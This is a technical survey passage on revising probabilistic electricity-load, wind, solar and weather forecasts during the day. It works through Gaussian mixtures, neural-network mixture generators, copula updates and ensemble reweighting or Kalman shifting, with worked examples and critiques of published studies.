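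In *Risk-limiting Load Restoration for Resilience Enhancement with Intermittent Energy Resources*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2017) conditioned on the day's own readings. They simulated small local grids that a disaster had cut off from the main network from 7:00 to 17:00, each with a diesel generator, a battery and either a wind turbine or solar panels. Assuming that such grids may have no forecasting tool, they fitted a 40-component mixture to past output for those ten hours and updated it every hour with the latest measurements. The controller reconnected only as much load as it could supply with 90% probability.

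The score was the number of hours each load was supplied, weighted by the load's priority. In one of the grids it was 513.3 with updating and 342.6 without, a gain of 50%. The narrower distribution let the controller count on more wind power and save diesel. But the version without updating used only the historical distribution. A day-ahead forecast would have started out narrower, so the readings would have improved it less.

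An appendix repeats the test with single expected values in place of distributions. The updated forecast scored 568.2 and the alternative 408.3. According to the text, the alternative was a persistence forecast, which carries the latest reading forward, but the table labels it the distribution without updating, so the result is hard to interpret.

The mixture also fitted the past data much better than a single Gaussian or either of two copula models, with a log-likelihood of 7,132 against 1,835 for the Gaussian. Some of that advantage comes from its size, since a mixture of 40 components over ten hours has 2,639 free parameters, compared with 65 for a single Gaussian. Wang and colleagues had 1,000 days for fitting, an average of 25 per component, which is very few for estimating the 55 variances and covariances that each component needs.

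### Letting a neural network produce the components

The Living Forecast, by Bölat and colleagues, uses a conditional variational autoencoder as its day-ahead model, which avoids fitting each component separately. The model consists of two neural networks trained together, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a past day and summarises it as a distribution over unobserved numbers, the latent variables. The decoder takes a draw of the latent variables and the inputs for the day, such as the calendar, and outputs a Gaussian for the whole day. Training favours decoders that give a high density to the actual day, and keeps the encoder's distributions close to a standard normal distribution.

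Forecasting requires only the decoder. The evening before, the forecaster draws the latent variables K times from a standard normal distribution and runs the decoder on each draw with the inputs for the next day. This gives K Gaussians, each with a weight of 1/K, and K can be changed without retraining. The intraday updates then need only the two mixture steps.

The covariance matrices come from the pattern dictionary that Bölat and Tindemans (2024), in *GUIDE-VAE*, developed to generate realistic electricity data:

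Σ = U diag(s)² Uᵀ + ξI

Each column of U is a pattern over the day, scaled to length 1, and the network outputs the strengths s, one for each pattern. I is the identity matrix. One can think of a forecast error as a sum of these patterns, each multiplied by its strength and an independent random number, plus a small independent error with variance ξ in every hour.

For the three-period day, a pattern that is equal in all periods, (1, 1, 1)/√3, with a strength of 3 adds 9/3 = 3 to every entry of the covariance matrix. With ξ = 1, each variance is 4 and each covariance is 3, so the gain from morning to evening is 3/4 = 0.75. Adding a tilt pattern, (1, 0, −1)/√2, with a strength of √2 raises the morning and evening variances to 5 and lowers their covariance to 2, so the gain falls to 0.4. A network can assign a higher probability to the day swinging from one side of the forecast to the other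 by raising only the strength of the tilt pattern.

For an hourly day, the network outputs 100 strengths instead of 300 variances and covariances. The formula's first term cannot produce a negative variance, and ξ adds some variance in every direction, so the matrix always has an inverse. Bölat and Tindemans (2025), in *One Model to Forecast Them All and in Entity Distributions Bind Them*, point out that a larger ξ makes the calculation more stable but adds noise that is unrelated from hour to hour. They also set a minimum for the strengths, since training could otherwise lead the network to ignore the dictionary. They used this kind of network to forecast for many separate entities, such as households, with a single model.

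### Drawing trajectories and choosing the number of components

Users often want a set of sampled trajectories instead of a formula. Bölat and colleagues produce them in three steps:

1. Draw a component at random, with probabilities equal to the new weights.
2. Compute the conditional mean and covariance matrix of that component, unless an earlier draw has already done so, and store them.
3. Draw a trajectory for the remaining hours from that Gaussian.

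Storing the results saves work when a few components hold most of the weight, but only in the second step. The new weights require the density of the readings under every component, and with full covariance matrices each density needs its own matrix calculation. The total is still small, roughly a million operations at midday for 500 components with hourly data.

More components approximate the trained network better but take more computation. To choose K, Bölat and colleagues generate two sets of artificial days. One comes from the network with fresh draws of the latent variables. The other comes from the K-component mixture itself, so each of its days comes from one component and the weights can converge on it. For every update time, they condition the mixture on the earlier part of each day and compute the negative log-likelihood of the rest. If K is too small, many of the network's days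 fall between the components and score much worse than the mixture's days. The K with the smallest average gap between the two sets' scores was 500 for electricity consumption and 20 for solar output. The method needs no real test data, but for the same reason it can't detect a network that describes real days badly.

### Results for Spanish customers and Dutch solar panels

The data are hourly consumption readings from 6,830 homes, offices and businesses in the Spanish province of Gipuzkoa from June 2021 to May 2022. They cover about 2.5 million customer-days, split 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The inputs were the month, the day of the week and the customer's consumption on the previous day. The model uses the logarithm of consumption because consumption has occasional high peaks, so an update multiplies the forecast for later hours by a factor instead of adding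 a fixed amount. A special scale gives hours of zero consumption a value far below the rest.

The solar data come from 175 households in Utrecht over four years, in 15-minute steps. The inputs are the previous day's output and a weather forecast of sunshine and cloud cover.

For both datasets, the conditioned forecast beat the unrevised one on all four measures: negative log-likelihood, CRPS, the root mean squared error of the mean forecast, and the average distance between sampled trajectories and the outcome. The largest improvement was 25%, and the typical one was smaller. Under a single Gaussian, one would expect a 25% improvement from a reading that has a correlation of 0.66 with the hour being forecast.

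For consumption, the largest gains were in the hours just after the update time, and they shrank for hours further ahead. There were also gains within two blocks of the day, from about 2:00 to 6:00 and from about 10:00 to 18:00. Bölat and colleagues explain that people leave home and return outside these blocks, at times that are hard to predict from earlier readings. Early-morning consumption is also easy to forecast the day before, so a given percentage gain there amounts to less electricity.

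These hour-by-hour results use the average distance between the outcome and the sampled trajectories, which rewards overconfidence. If the true evening distribution has a standard deviation of 1.54, a forecaster who issues that distribution gets an average distance of 1.73, while one who issues only its mean, with no uncertainty, gets 1.23. Conditioning narrows the forecast, so this measure would improve somewhat even if the forecast became too narrow. CRPS and negative log-likelihood don't have this flaw, and both also improved. But the study reports no interval coverage or PIT values, which would show directly whether the revised distributions were too narrow.

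For solar output, updates around noon helped most. Early-morning readings contain little information about the rest of the day. On real solar data the gains were modest, and smaller than on days simulated from the model. The journal version of the study (2026) suggests two reasons. Errors in the weather forecast and fast-moving clouds limit how well morning readings can predict the afternoon, and the day-ahead model already captures the regular daily rise and fall of sunshine. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiments do not test them. Another possibility is that the network learned correlations that don't match those of real days. Tests on simulated days can't detect this fault, because the model generates those days from the same learned correlations.

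Results on the real consumption days were about the same as on the simulated ones, except that the negative log-likelihood was better. Bölat and colleagues conclude that the real test days were more typical and so easier to predict. The same pattern would appear if the forecast distributions were too wide, because real outcomes would then fall closer to the centre than simulated ones.

The study compared conditioning only with the unrevised forecast, not with a retrained model or a simple correction by the latest error. The correction would be a harder baseline to beat, because most of the gains from conditioning came just after the update time, when the correction should also do well. The results also cover only individual customers and rooftops, and the errors of a whole region's load, which average over many customers, may behave quite differently.

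### When one component takes all the weight

Each reading multiplies the ratio of two weights by a factor, and so adds a term to the ratio's logarithm. In the factory example with independent periods, this logarithm was 0 the evening before, 1 after the morning and 2.875 after noon. Small hourly differences can therefore add up to near-certainty.

Take two components whose means differ by only half a standard deviation in every period, with independent errors, and suppose that one of them is correct. On average, each reading adds 0.5² / 2 = 0.125 to the logarithm of the ratio in favour of the correct component. The result by noon depends heavily on how often the meter reports:

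| Readings by noon | Average logarithm of the ratio | Weight of the correct component at that value |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (hourly) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 48 (every 15 minutes) | 6 | 0.998 |
| 144 (every 5 minutes) | 18 | 0.99999998 |

Consecutive errors are strongly correlated, so readings every five minutes contain less than twelve times as much information as hourly readings. A diagonal covariance matrix still treats each reading as independent evidence. Including covariances within the components reduces this overcounting. In the factory example, the noon reading added 1.875 to the logarithm when the periods were treated as independent, but only 0.875 when they were treated as correlated.

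The components in the Living Forecast are random draws that stand in for a continuous range of possible days, so a real day usually lies between them. The weight still converges on the component that fits the readings best, as it should if that component had produced the day, and the forecast loses the uncertainty that came from the differences between components. Reweighting samples by how well they fit the readings causes the same problem, which *Unsupervised Learning of Sampling Distributions for Particle Filters* (2023) describes. The problem is somewhat less severe for a mixture, because the last remaining component still has its own spread and, if its covariance matrix isn't diagonal, still responds to new readings.

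*Scaled unscented transform Gaussian sum filter* (Luo, Moroz and Hoteit, 2010) describes this collapse in filters that track a changing system with a mixture. A reading far from a component's mean makes that component's weight tiny. If the filter keeps carrying the tiny weights forward, one component can end up with a weight close to 1, and the mixture is then in effect a single Kalman filter.

They propose replacing the mixture after each update with a new one that has the same overall mean and covariance matrix. The new components can have equal weights and share one covariance matrix. Their centres lie symmetrically around the overall mean. A number c between 0 and 1 divides the total variance, with a share c² coming from the distance between the centres and the remaining 1 − c² from the variance within each component. With c = 0 all the components coincide, and with c = 1 each shrinks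 to a single point.

For the factory example with independent periods, the noon forecast after a morning reading of 9 has a mean of 10.66 and a standard deviation of 2.99. With c = 0.6, the method replaces this forecast with three equally weighted components centred on 8.46, 10.66 and 12.85, each with a standard deviation of 2.39. To preserve the dependence between hours, the forecaster would apply the same step to noon and evening jointly. The new mixture can again adapt to later readings, but it does not keep the original's shape. The original gave a 27% chance that the factory was closed and the noon load would be around 7, whereas the replacement is symmetric about its mean.

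## Conditioning when the hourly distributions are not Gaussian: copulas

Wind output can't fall below zero or rise above the farm's capacity, and a household's load is usually low with occasional high peaks. A forecaster may already have good hourly distributions for these quantities, perhaps as lists of quantiles, and may not want to replace them with Gaussians just to update them. A copula adds the dependence between hours and leaves the hourly distributions unchanged.

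A copula is the joint distribution of the day's PIT values. In a calibrated forecast, each hour's PIT value is uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of that hour's distribution. The joint distribution of the PIT values therefore contains only the dependence between hours. By Sklar's theorem, any joint distribution splits into its hourly distributions and a copula. For the three-period day, with uᵢ = Fᵢ(xᵢ) as the PIT value of period i:

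p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = c(u₁, u₂, u₃) × p₁(x₁) × p₂(x₂) × p₃(x₃)

The function c is the copula density. Bayes' rule then gives the noon density after a morning reading:

p(x₂ | x₁) = c(u₁, u₂) × p₂(x₂)

Conditioning on the morning reading multiplies the original noon density by a factor that depends only on the two PIT values. In the example, after a morning reading of 13, the noon value at the 88th percentile of the original forecast is 3.4 times as likely as before, and the median is 0.23 times as likely.

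### The Gaussian copula step by step

The usual choice is the Gaussian copula, which Pinson, Papaefthymiou and colleagues (2009), in *From probabilistic forecasts to statistical scenarios of short-term wind power production*, call the simplest assumption about the dependence. The forecaster converts each PIT value to a normal score, the point on the standard normal distribution with the same cumulative probability, treats the scores as jointly Gaussian, and estimates their correlations from past forecasts and outcomes. An update then takes four steps.

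1. Compute the PIT value of each reading. For a morning at 13, it is 0.933.
2. Convert it to a normal score, z = Φ⁻¹(0.933) = 1.5.
3. Condition the scores with the Gaussian formulas, using means of 0 and variances of 1. The noon score has mean 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 and standard deviation √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6.
4. Map the result back through each remaining hour's own distribution. A noon score s corresponds to the load F₂⁻¹(Φ(s)).

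The next table shows the last step applied to three noon forecasts. The skewed load is lognormal with a median of 12, and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.2. The wind farm is equally likely to produce anything from 0 to 100 megawatts.

| Revised forecast for noon | Score | Percentile of the day-ahead distribution | Normal load (GW) | Skewed load (GW) | Wind farm (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
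| 5% quantile | 0.21 | 58th | 12.4 | 12.5 | 58 |
| Median | 1.20 | 88th | 14.4 | 15.3 | 88 |
| 95% quantile | 2.19 | 99th | 16.4 | 18.6 | 99 |

The normal column matches the earlier Gaussian update. For the wind farm, a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would put the 95% quantile at 113 megawatts, which is impossible. The update moves the evening's median to the 83rd percentile of its original distribution, and the central 90% interval now runs from the 38th to the 99th percentile.

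The spread of the forecast now depends on the morning reading, even though the standard deviation of the score does not. For the skewed load, the 90% interval is 6.1 gigawatts wide after a morning reading of 13 gigawatts and 3.8 after a reading of 7. To get whole trajectories, the forecaster draws the noon and evening scores together from their conditional Gaussian and converts each score back to a load.

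### A weather forecast updated through its PIT values

Nipen, West and Stull (2011), in *Updating Short-Term Probabilistic Weather Forecasts of Continuous Variables Using Recent Observations*, revise forecasts during the day by treating the sequence of PIT values as a first-order Markov process, in which the next value depends only on the current one. A transition function gives the probability of each possible change from one time to the next. PIT values are highly correlated in time, so when one reading falls near the top of its forecast distribution, the next is likely to do the same.

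The running example is a special case of such a process. If its correlation of 0.8 held between consecutive hours, the interval for the score one hour ahead would be 40% narrower than the original, but the interval six hours ahead would be less than 4% narrower.

Nipen and colleagues tested the method on forecasts from an operational ensemble system, which runs several weather simulations to represent the uncertainty. The updated distributions were considerably narrower for the first few hours after an observation, then widened back to the original. Over those first hours, the update significantly improved CRPS and the ignorance score (the negative log-likelihood), and it also reduced the mean absolute error of the median. The update took very little computation because it requires no new weather simulation.

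Because only the latest PIT value counts, the sequences (0.5, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.99, 0.95, 0.9) produce the same revision, although the weather seems to be moving away from the forecast in the first and back towards it in the second. A Gaussian copula with a general correlation matrix can produce a different revision for each.

### Load, wind and solar studies

Researchers in energy forecasting have mostly used copulas to draw scenarios for the next day. Pinson and colleagues did this for a 21-megawatt Danish wind farm, with hourly forecasts up to 43 hours ahead. They estimated the correlation matrix recursively, giving most of the weight to about the last week of data, and drew each scenario without conditioning on the errors already seen that day. Errors between 12 and 32 hours ahead were strongly correlated 300 hours into the data, but that pattern had disappeared after 2,500 hours.

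*Weather-Informed Probabilistic Forecasting and Scenario Generation in Power Systems* (2024) generates 200 scenarios for each load, wind and solar forecast with and without a Gaussian copula, and finds that the copula better captures the joint distribution of the total across sites. Jeschke, Faulwasser and Fried (2025), in *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting of Residential Loads*, generate synthetic loads for Australian households using vine copulas, which model dependence by combining two-variable copulas. Yao and colleagues compare a Gaussian copula with other scenario generators for data centres.

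Two studies, *ATLAS* (2024) and *Modeling multivariate intraday forecast update processes for wind power* (Kolkmann, Ostmeier and Weber, 2024), model how forecasts change during the day. *ATLAS*, a simulator of European short-term electricity markets, uses Gaussian copulas to simulate sequences of changes between successive forecasts for the same hour, so that the simulated market participants receive realistic revisions. Such models are useful for planning trades, but they don't give a rule for turning a morning reading into a new evening forecast.

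*Probabilistic Load Forecasting of Distribution Power Systems based on Empirical Copulas* (Austnes, Paolone and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to conditioning during the day. Its empirical copula assumes no formula for the dependence. The method replaces each variable with its rank in the historical data and gives more weight to past days whose ranks resemble the current ones. It uses the weighted days to estimate the distribution of the load in the next quarter-hour, draws a value from it, and uses that value as an input for the following step. The inputs are 19 earlier loads, from 15 minutes to a week before, and a temperature forecast.

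The forecaster could start this procedure at 10:00 and run it to midnight. In their 2025 journal article, Austnes and colleagues instead supplied data up to 10:00 and scored the forecast for the following day, as the day-ahead market requires. *A Comparative Analysis of Empirical Copula and Quantile Regression Methods* (Perna, Austnes and Gerini, 2024) also keeps to the day-ahead market.

For a district in the Swiss town of Rolle, the empirical copula had a CRPS of 1,481 over seven days in January 2019, against 1,981 for quantile regression, which fits each quantile by a separate linear formula. The regression was at a disadvantage because it used only temperature and the loads two and seven days earlier. The copula's result also depends on a smoothing width that Austnes and colleagues chose by hand. In forecasts of the district's total load for the same week, the hand-picked width gave a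 CRPS of 1,587, while an automatically chosen width gave 3,511, far worse than quantile regression.

### Calibration comes first

The copula steps assume that a PIT value of 0.933 is higher than 93.3% of past PIT values for that hour. Suppose the forecaster had wrongly given the morning a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, and the noon forecast was right. A reading of 13 would then have a PIT value of 0.9987 and a score of 3. With a correlation of 0.8, the noon median would move to 16.8 instead of 14.4.

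Nipen and Stull (2011) correct this in *Calibrating probabilistic forecasts from an NWP ensemble* by relabelling the forecast's cumulative probabilities to match past frequencies. In the example, 93.3% of past mornings had PIT values below 0.9987, so the forecaster relabels 0.9987 as 0.933. The score is again 1.5 and the noon median 14.4. The distributions for the remaining hours need the same correction, because the last step maps the scores back through them. The system that Nipen built for stations in North America, described in *A component-based probabilistic weather forecasting system for operational usage* (2012), therefore calibrates forecasts before updating them.

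Pinson and colleagues checked their scores against the standard normal distribution. Averaged over all lead times, the standard deviation was 0.95 and the skewness −0.20, instead of 1 and 0. They attribute the differences to forecasts that were slightly unreliable at low output. Even if the scores for every hour passed this check, they might not be *jointly* Gaussian, which the conditioning step requires.

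Quantile forecasts also need an assumed shape for the tails. If the highest quantile is 95% and the reading is above it, the forecaster can't get a PIT value without one. Pinson and colleagues use exponential tails that end at zero and full capacity. The choice of tail matters most on unusual mornings. A PIT value of 0.99 moves the noon median to the 97th percentile of the original noon forecast, and one of 0.999 moves it beyond the 99th. A PIT value of exactly 1 gives an infinite score, and the update fails.

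### Zeros at night and output at capacity

A reading has a unique PIT value only if the forecast distribution has no jumps, and those for wind and solar often do. Terrén-Serrano and Ludkovski note that output is frequently exactly zero or exactly at capacity, sometimes for many hours, and that the resulting dependence is extremely difficult to capture statistically. Their method avoids the problem by reusing past days, which already contain these values.

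Suppose a forecaster gives a wind farm a 30% chance of zero output in the morning and again at noon, with a correlation of 0.8 between the scores. The morning reading is zero. Its PIT value could be anything between 0 and 0.3, and the choice has a large effect:

| Treatment of the zero reading | Probability of zero output at noon |
|---|---|
| PIT value drawn at random, 0.29 | 45% |
| PIT value drawn at random, 0.01 | 99% |
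| Middle of the range, 0.15 | 69% |
| Score known only to be below Φ⁻¹(0.3) = −0.52 | 70% |

The last row gives the correct answer under the model. Averaging over many random draws gives the same 70%, but a single draw can be badly wrong. Using the middle of the range works well here, but it understates the uncertainty because it treats the score as exactly known. After several zeros in a row, the forecaster has to draw the scores for those hours jointly, because separate draws ignore the correlation between them. The same approach applies to output at capacity, at the other end of the scale.

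Mapping back is straightforward. Every noon score below −0.52 becomes zero output, so the revised forecast keeps a positive probability of zero output. Solar output at night is certain to be zero, so the reading contains no information and the forecaster can leave those hours out. Around dawn and dusk, forecasters often divide the output by what a clear sky would give, which removes the effect of the sun's height.

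Another approach is to transform the data and fit a Gaussian directly. If x is the share of capacity, the logit ln(x / (1 − x)) stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. Zero and full output become infinite, so the forecaster first has to move them inward. Replacing full output with 0.99 gives a logit of 4.6, while 0.999 gives 6.9, so the arbitrary cut-off changes the size of the surprise.

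### Joint extremes

Under a Gaussian copula, extremes in different hours become nearly independent as they get rarer. With a correlation of 0.8, if the morning exceeds its 90th percentile, noon has a 56% chance of exceeding its own. That chance falls to 38% at the 99th percentile and 26% at the 99.9th, and it continues towards zero. If a heatwave or a storm causes the largest errors, those errors probably persist across hours more than a Gaussian copula implies.

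A Student-t copula keeps some dependence in the tails. The forecaster replaces Φ with the Student-t distribution function when computing the scores, conditions them with the Student-t formulas, and maps back as before. With five degrees of freedom and the same correlation parameter, the chance that noon is as extreme as the morning levels off at about 45% as the threshold for an extreme rises.

If the morning value is exactly at its 99.9th percentile, the Gaussian copula gives a 15% chance that noon will be above its own 99.9th percentile, and the Student-t copula gives 24%. The Student-t copula also gives about a 1% chance that noon will fall below its median, compared with about 1 in 50,000 for the Gaussian. It therefore gives more probability both to an extreme that lasts and to one that disappears by noon, as a faulty reading would. Its degrees of freedom are hard to estimate, though,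 because joint extremes are rare in any archive.

### Does separate modelling make the forecast inconsistent?

Copula users commonly fit the hourly distributions first and then the dependence between the transformed values. *Multivariate Simulation-based Forecasting for Intraday Power Markets* (2023), a study of electricity prices, calls this the canonical approach. Bölat and colleagues object that it can introduce "structural inconsistencies", but they give no example and do not test the claim.

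Any set of hourly distributions combined with any copula makes a valid joint distribution, and Bayes' rule applies to it as usual, so the objection fails in theory. In practice, separate models can still conflict in several ways.

Conditioning on the day's readings counts them twice if the hourly forecasts already use them. Pinson and colleagues' wind forecasts, for example, were updated every hour, partly from recent measurements. Suppose an update has already moved the noon forecast to 14.4, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Conditioning that forecast on the morning's original score of 1.5 would wrongly raise it to 15.8. To avoid this, the forecaster has to take the hourly distributions, PIT values and correlations from forecasts issued at the same time of day.

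The hourly distributions usually change with each day's weather forecast, but the copula often stays the same, so it may also misrepresent the dependence between hours on a given day. Pinson and colleagues expected errors to be much more interdependent on days when the forecast might get the timing of the weather wrong. A forecaster can let the correlations vary with the weather or the season, as Gioia and colleagues did for a Gaussian model.

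A separate forecast of the day's total can also contradict the copula. In the example, the hourly distributions and correlations imply a standard deviation of 5.5 gigawatts for the total. If another model gives 4 gigawatts, at least one of the two figures is wrong.

Modelling the hourly distributions and their dependence together avoids some of these clashes but makes individual faults harder to fix. In the pattern-based network of Bölat and colleagues, strengthening one daily pattern changes both the hourly variances and the correlations. With a copula, the forecaster can recalibrate a single hour without changing the dependence between hours. None of these studies conditions both a copula and a jointly trained network on the same days, so there is no direct evidence on which gives the better revision.

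## Updating a forecast that exists only as samples

Many forecasts come without a formula for their joint distribution. A weather centre runs its model a few dozen times from slightly different starting conditions and issues the resulting trajectories as an ensemble. Many neural networks also output only sampled days. The table shows ten such trajectories for the three-period day. They have the usual means of 10, 12 and 11 gigawatts, and their spread and correlations are close to those of the example.

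| Trajectory | Morning | Noon | Evening | Weight after a morning reading of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 12 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | 8 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 10 | 13 | 13 | 0.006 |
| 7 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 0.071 |
| 8 | 11 | 14 | 12 | 0.071 |
| 9 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 0.319 |
| 10 | 13 | 15 | 14 | 0.526 |

### Reweighting the trajectories

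The simplest update keeps the trajectories unchanged and reweights them. This is the weight update for a Gaussian mixture, with each component reduced to a single trajectory. The ten trajectories each start with weight 1/10. If the morning reading is 13 and its error has standard deviation r, the forecaster multiplies the weight of a trajectory with morning value m by exp(−(13 − m)² / 2r²), then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

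The last column of the table uses r = 1. The noon forecast becomes 13.97 (standard deviation 1.24), the weighted average of the noon values, and the evening forecast becomes 12.64 (standard deviation 1.48). With the same reading error, the Gaussian formulas gave 13.92 (standard deviation 1.40) for noon and 12.54 (standard deviation 1.64) for the evening.

These figures are close, but they rest on very few trajectories. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, 1/Σw², where the sum runs over the squared weights. It equals 10 when all ten weights are equal and 1 when a single trajectory has all the weight. After the morning reading it is 2.6. It depends on how surprising the reading is and how accurate the forecaster takes the meter to be:

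| Morning reading | Standard deviation of the reading error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 6.3 |
| 13 | 2 | 6.0 |
| 13 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 13 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 1 | 1.1 |

After a reading of 16, trajectory 10 has 97% of the weight. The noon forecast has a mean of 14.9 and a standard deviation of 0.35, whereas the Gaussian update gives a mean of 15.8 and a standard deviation of 1.40. Reweighting can't produce a noon value above 15, because no trajectory has one, and the forecast is narrowest after the most surprising morning reading. With a perfect meter the method fails, because a trajectory would have to match the reading exactly to keep any weight.

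The effective sample size shrinks as more readings arrive. If the errors of successive hours were independent, with a forecast standard deviation of 2 and a reading error of 1, a reading with a typical surprise would cut it to about 38% of its previous value. After twelve such hours, the forecaster would need about a million trajectories to have the equivalent of ten. Real errors persist from hour to hour, so the loss is slower but follows the same pattern. According to *Ensemble Kalman methods for high-dimensional hierarchical dynamic space-time models* (2017), one trajectory ends up with nearly all the weight unless the ensemble size grows exponentially with the variance of the log-likelihood across trajectories. This happens because the weight falls off exponentially with distance, so the closest sample can outweigh all the others together, according to *Ensemble Transport Adaptive Importance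 Sampling* (2015).

A common remedy is to soften the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. With r = 1, using a power of a quarter is equivalent to doubling the reading error to 2. The effective sample size rises from 2.6 to 6.0, but the noon forecast moves only to 13.1. *Weighted RML using ensemble-methods for data assimilation* (2023) tested a range of powers on 200 simulations of underground flow, scoring forecasts for nine wells. When the effective sample size was small, the log score was poor even though only the best simulations counted, because their narrow spread made small errors look highly improbable. Softening the weights improved the score quickly at first, but beyond a certain point the score slowly worsened as poor simulations gained weight.

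Dong and Zhang, in *OBEST*, use a cruder version for tropical cyclone tracks, keeping only the ensemble members whose storm is closest to the latest observed position. In the example, keeping the four trajectories within 2 gigawatts of the reading gives a noon mean of 13.25 gigawatts. This is too low because the reading lies at the edge of the ensemble, so the selected trajectories average only 11.75 gigawatts in the morning.

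Reweighting has a clear advantage for wind and solar power because it leaves every trajectory as the model produced it, preserving zeros, hours at full capacity and realistic ramps.

### Shifting the trajectories

The ensemble Kalman update keeps all ten trajectories in play by moving them. The forecaster estimates the gain from the ensemble itself, as the covariance between morning and noon across the trajectories divided by the variance of the morning values. Here this is 2.67 / 3.33 = 0.8 for noon and 2.11 / 3.33 = 0.63 for the evening. With an exact reading of 13, each trajectory then moves by the gain times its own distance from the reading:

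new noon = old noon + 0.8 × (13 − old morning)

Trajectory 1 moves from (7, 10, 9) to (13, 14.8, 12.8), trajectory 5 moves from (10, 11, 8) to (13, 13.4, 9.9), and trajectory 10 does not change. The new noon values have a mean of 14.4 and a standard deviation of 1.19, compared with 14.4 and 1.2 under the Gaussian formulas. The new evening values have a mean of 12.9 and a standard deviation of 1.49, compared with 12.92 and 1.54. The ten trajectories were built to match the example closely, but with ten random draws the estimated noon gain would typically be off by about 0.2.

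If the reading has an error variance of 1, the noon gain falls to 2.67 / 4.33 = 0.62. Moving every trajectory towards the same reading with this gain would leave a standard deviation of 1.24 at noon, which is too small because it ignores the reading's error. To account for that error, the forecaster can add a different random error to the reading for each trajectory, or use a square root filter, which moves the ensemble mean by the gain times the surprise and then shrinks the deviations from the mean to give the correct spread. The filter gives a noon forecast of 13.85 with a standard deviation of 1.38.

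The update can also be written with each new trajectory as a weighted sum of the old ones, a form that explains much of its use in weather forecasting. For the exact reading, new trajectory 1 is the sum of old trajectories 1 to 10 with weights 0.4, −0.4, −0.2, −0.2, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The weights add up to one, and some are negative. They give 14.8 at noon, as before, and 12.8 in the evening. The forecaster can calculate the weights from the morning values alone and then apply them to any later hour or any other quantity in the ensemble.

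Negative weights can also push the new trajectories outside the range of the old ones. For a wind farm, the shifted ensemble can contain output below zero or above capacity, which the forecaster has to cut off or avoid by working with transformed values.

### Localisation and inflation

Ensembles are small because each member requires a full run of the model, and a small ensemble gives unreliable covariances. Even if two hours are unrelated, the correlation estimated from ten trajectories has a standard deviation of about 0.33. If the true correlation between two hours is multiplied by 0.8 for each hour between them, it is only 0.07 at twelve hours, so the estimated gain for an hour that far ahead is mostly noise.

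Localisation reduces this noise by multiplying each covariance by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 with distance in space or time. It works like shrinking an archive covariance matrix, except that distant pairs shrink more than close ones. But it also removes real long-range relationships, such as wind errors whose correlation rises again beyond twelve hours.

A small ensemble understates the spread, for the same reason that a short archive of past days does, and inflation corrects this. With N trajectories from a Gaussian distribution and p exact readings, the variance for a remaining hour is on average (N − 1 − p) / (N − 1) of what it should be. With ten trajectories, this fraction is 7/9 after two readings and zero after nine, when all the trajectories are identical. The simplest form of inflation multiplies every deviation from the ensemble mean by a number slightly above one, such as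 1.03.

### Updating weather forecasts without running the model

Weather centres have a strong reason to want an update that takes little computation. The Japan Meteorological Agency issues its 39-hour regional ensemble only every six hours, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts issues its 15-day ensemble every twelve. New observations arrive between forecasts, but using them normally means re-estimating the current state of the atmosphere and running the model again. The ensemble Kalman update can instead adjust the existing forecast.

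Majumdar and Bishop, in *Ensemble-Based “Pre-emptive” Forecasts*, tried this on 30 cases from a winter storm campaign in 2000. They took 153 artificial observations over the north-east Pacific from the analysis of the American operational model and used them to update ensemble forecasts that were 24 to 36 hours old. The updated forecast beat the old one in 20 cases, but it beat a new run of the operational model in only 4, or 8 when the ensemble was 12 hours old. The new run had a large advantage because it started from the complete analysis, not just the 153 points.

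Etherton (2006), *Pre-emptive forecasts from an ensemble Kalman filter*, described the update as reweighting the 64 members of an ensemble, which is correct if the weights can be negative and can differ for each new trajectory. The full study, Etherton (2007), *Preemptive Forecasts Using an Ensemble Kalman Filter*, used a simple model of atmospheric flow to generate 300 days of artificial weather, and the same model with different forcing to forecast them. Each day, it used new observations to update the second half of the previous 48-hour forecast, which covered the next 24 hours. The updated forecast was more accurate than the original but slightly less accurate than a new 24-hour run that used the same observations. Localisation and allowing for model error each improved the updated forecast significantly.

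Madaus and Hakim (2015), in *Rapid, short-term ensemble forecast adjustment through offline data assimilation*, used surface observations to update operational ensembles from the European and Canadian centres. This reduced the errors in surface pressure for at least 18 to 24 hours after the observation, with the largest reduction, 9 to 15%, at 12 hours. Surface temperature forecasts improved for only 6 to 12 hours. Adding members from earlier forecasts to the ensemble reduced the errors further. The conference abstract *Rapid, Short-Term Forecast Adjustment Through Offline Ensemble Data Assimilation* (2014) explains that the method uses an ensemble rather than a long archive because the ensemble's covariances reflect the current weather.

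### When shifting equals running the model again

Potthast and Welzbacher (2018), in *Ultra Rapid Data Assimilation Based on Ensemble Filters*, proved that the update is exactly equivalent to running the model again if the model and the observations are linear. A linear model turns a weighted sum of starting states into the same weighted sum of forecasts, so it makes no difference whether the forecaster combines the trajectories before the run or after it. For several updates in a row, the forecaster multiplies the weight matrices:

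updated ensemble for hour k = original ensemble for hour k × W₁ × W₂ × … × Wⱼ

Each W contains the weights from one update, with one column for each new trajectory. The proof also holds if the forecaster has only some of the model's variables, provided the observations depend on those variables alone. A wind farm operator who receives an ensemble of output at one site can therefore update the ensemble without access to the weather model.

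With a nonlinear model, averaging the samples and then applying the model gives a different answer from applying the model to each sample and then averaging. The power in the wind grows with the cube of its speed. For speeds of 6 and 10 metres per second, averaging and then cubing gives 512, while cubing and then averaging gives 608.

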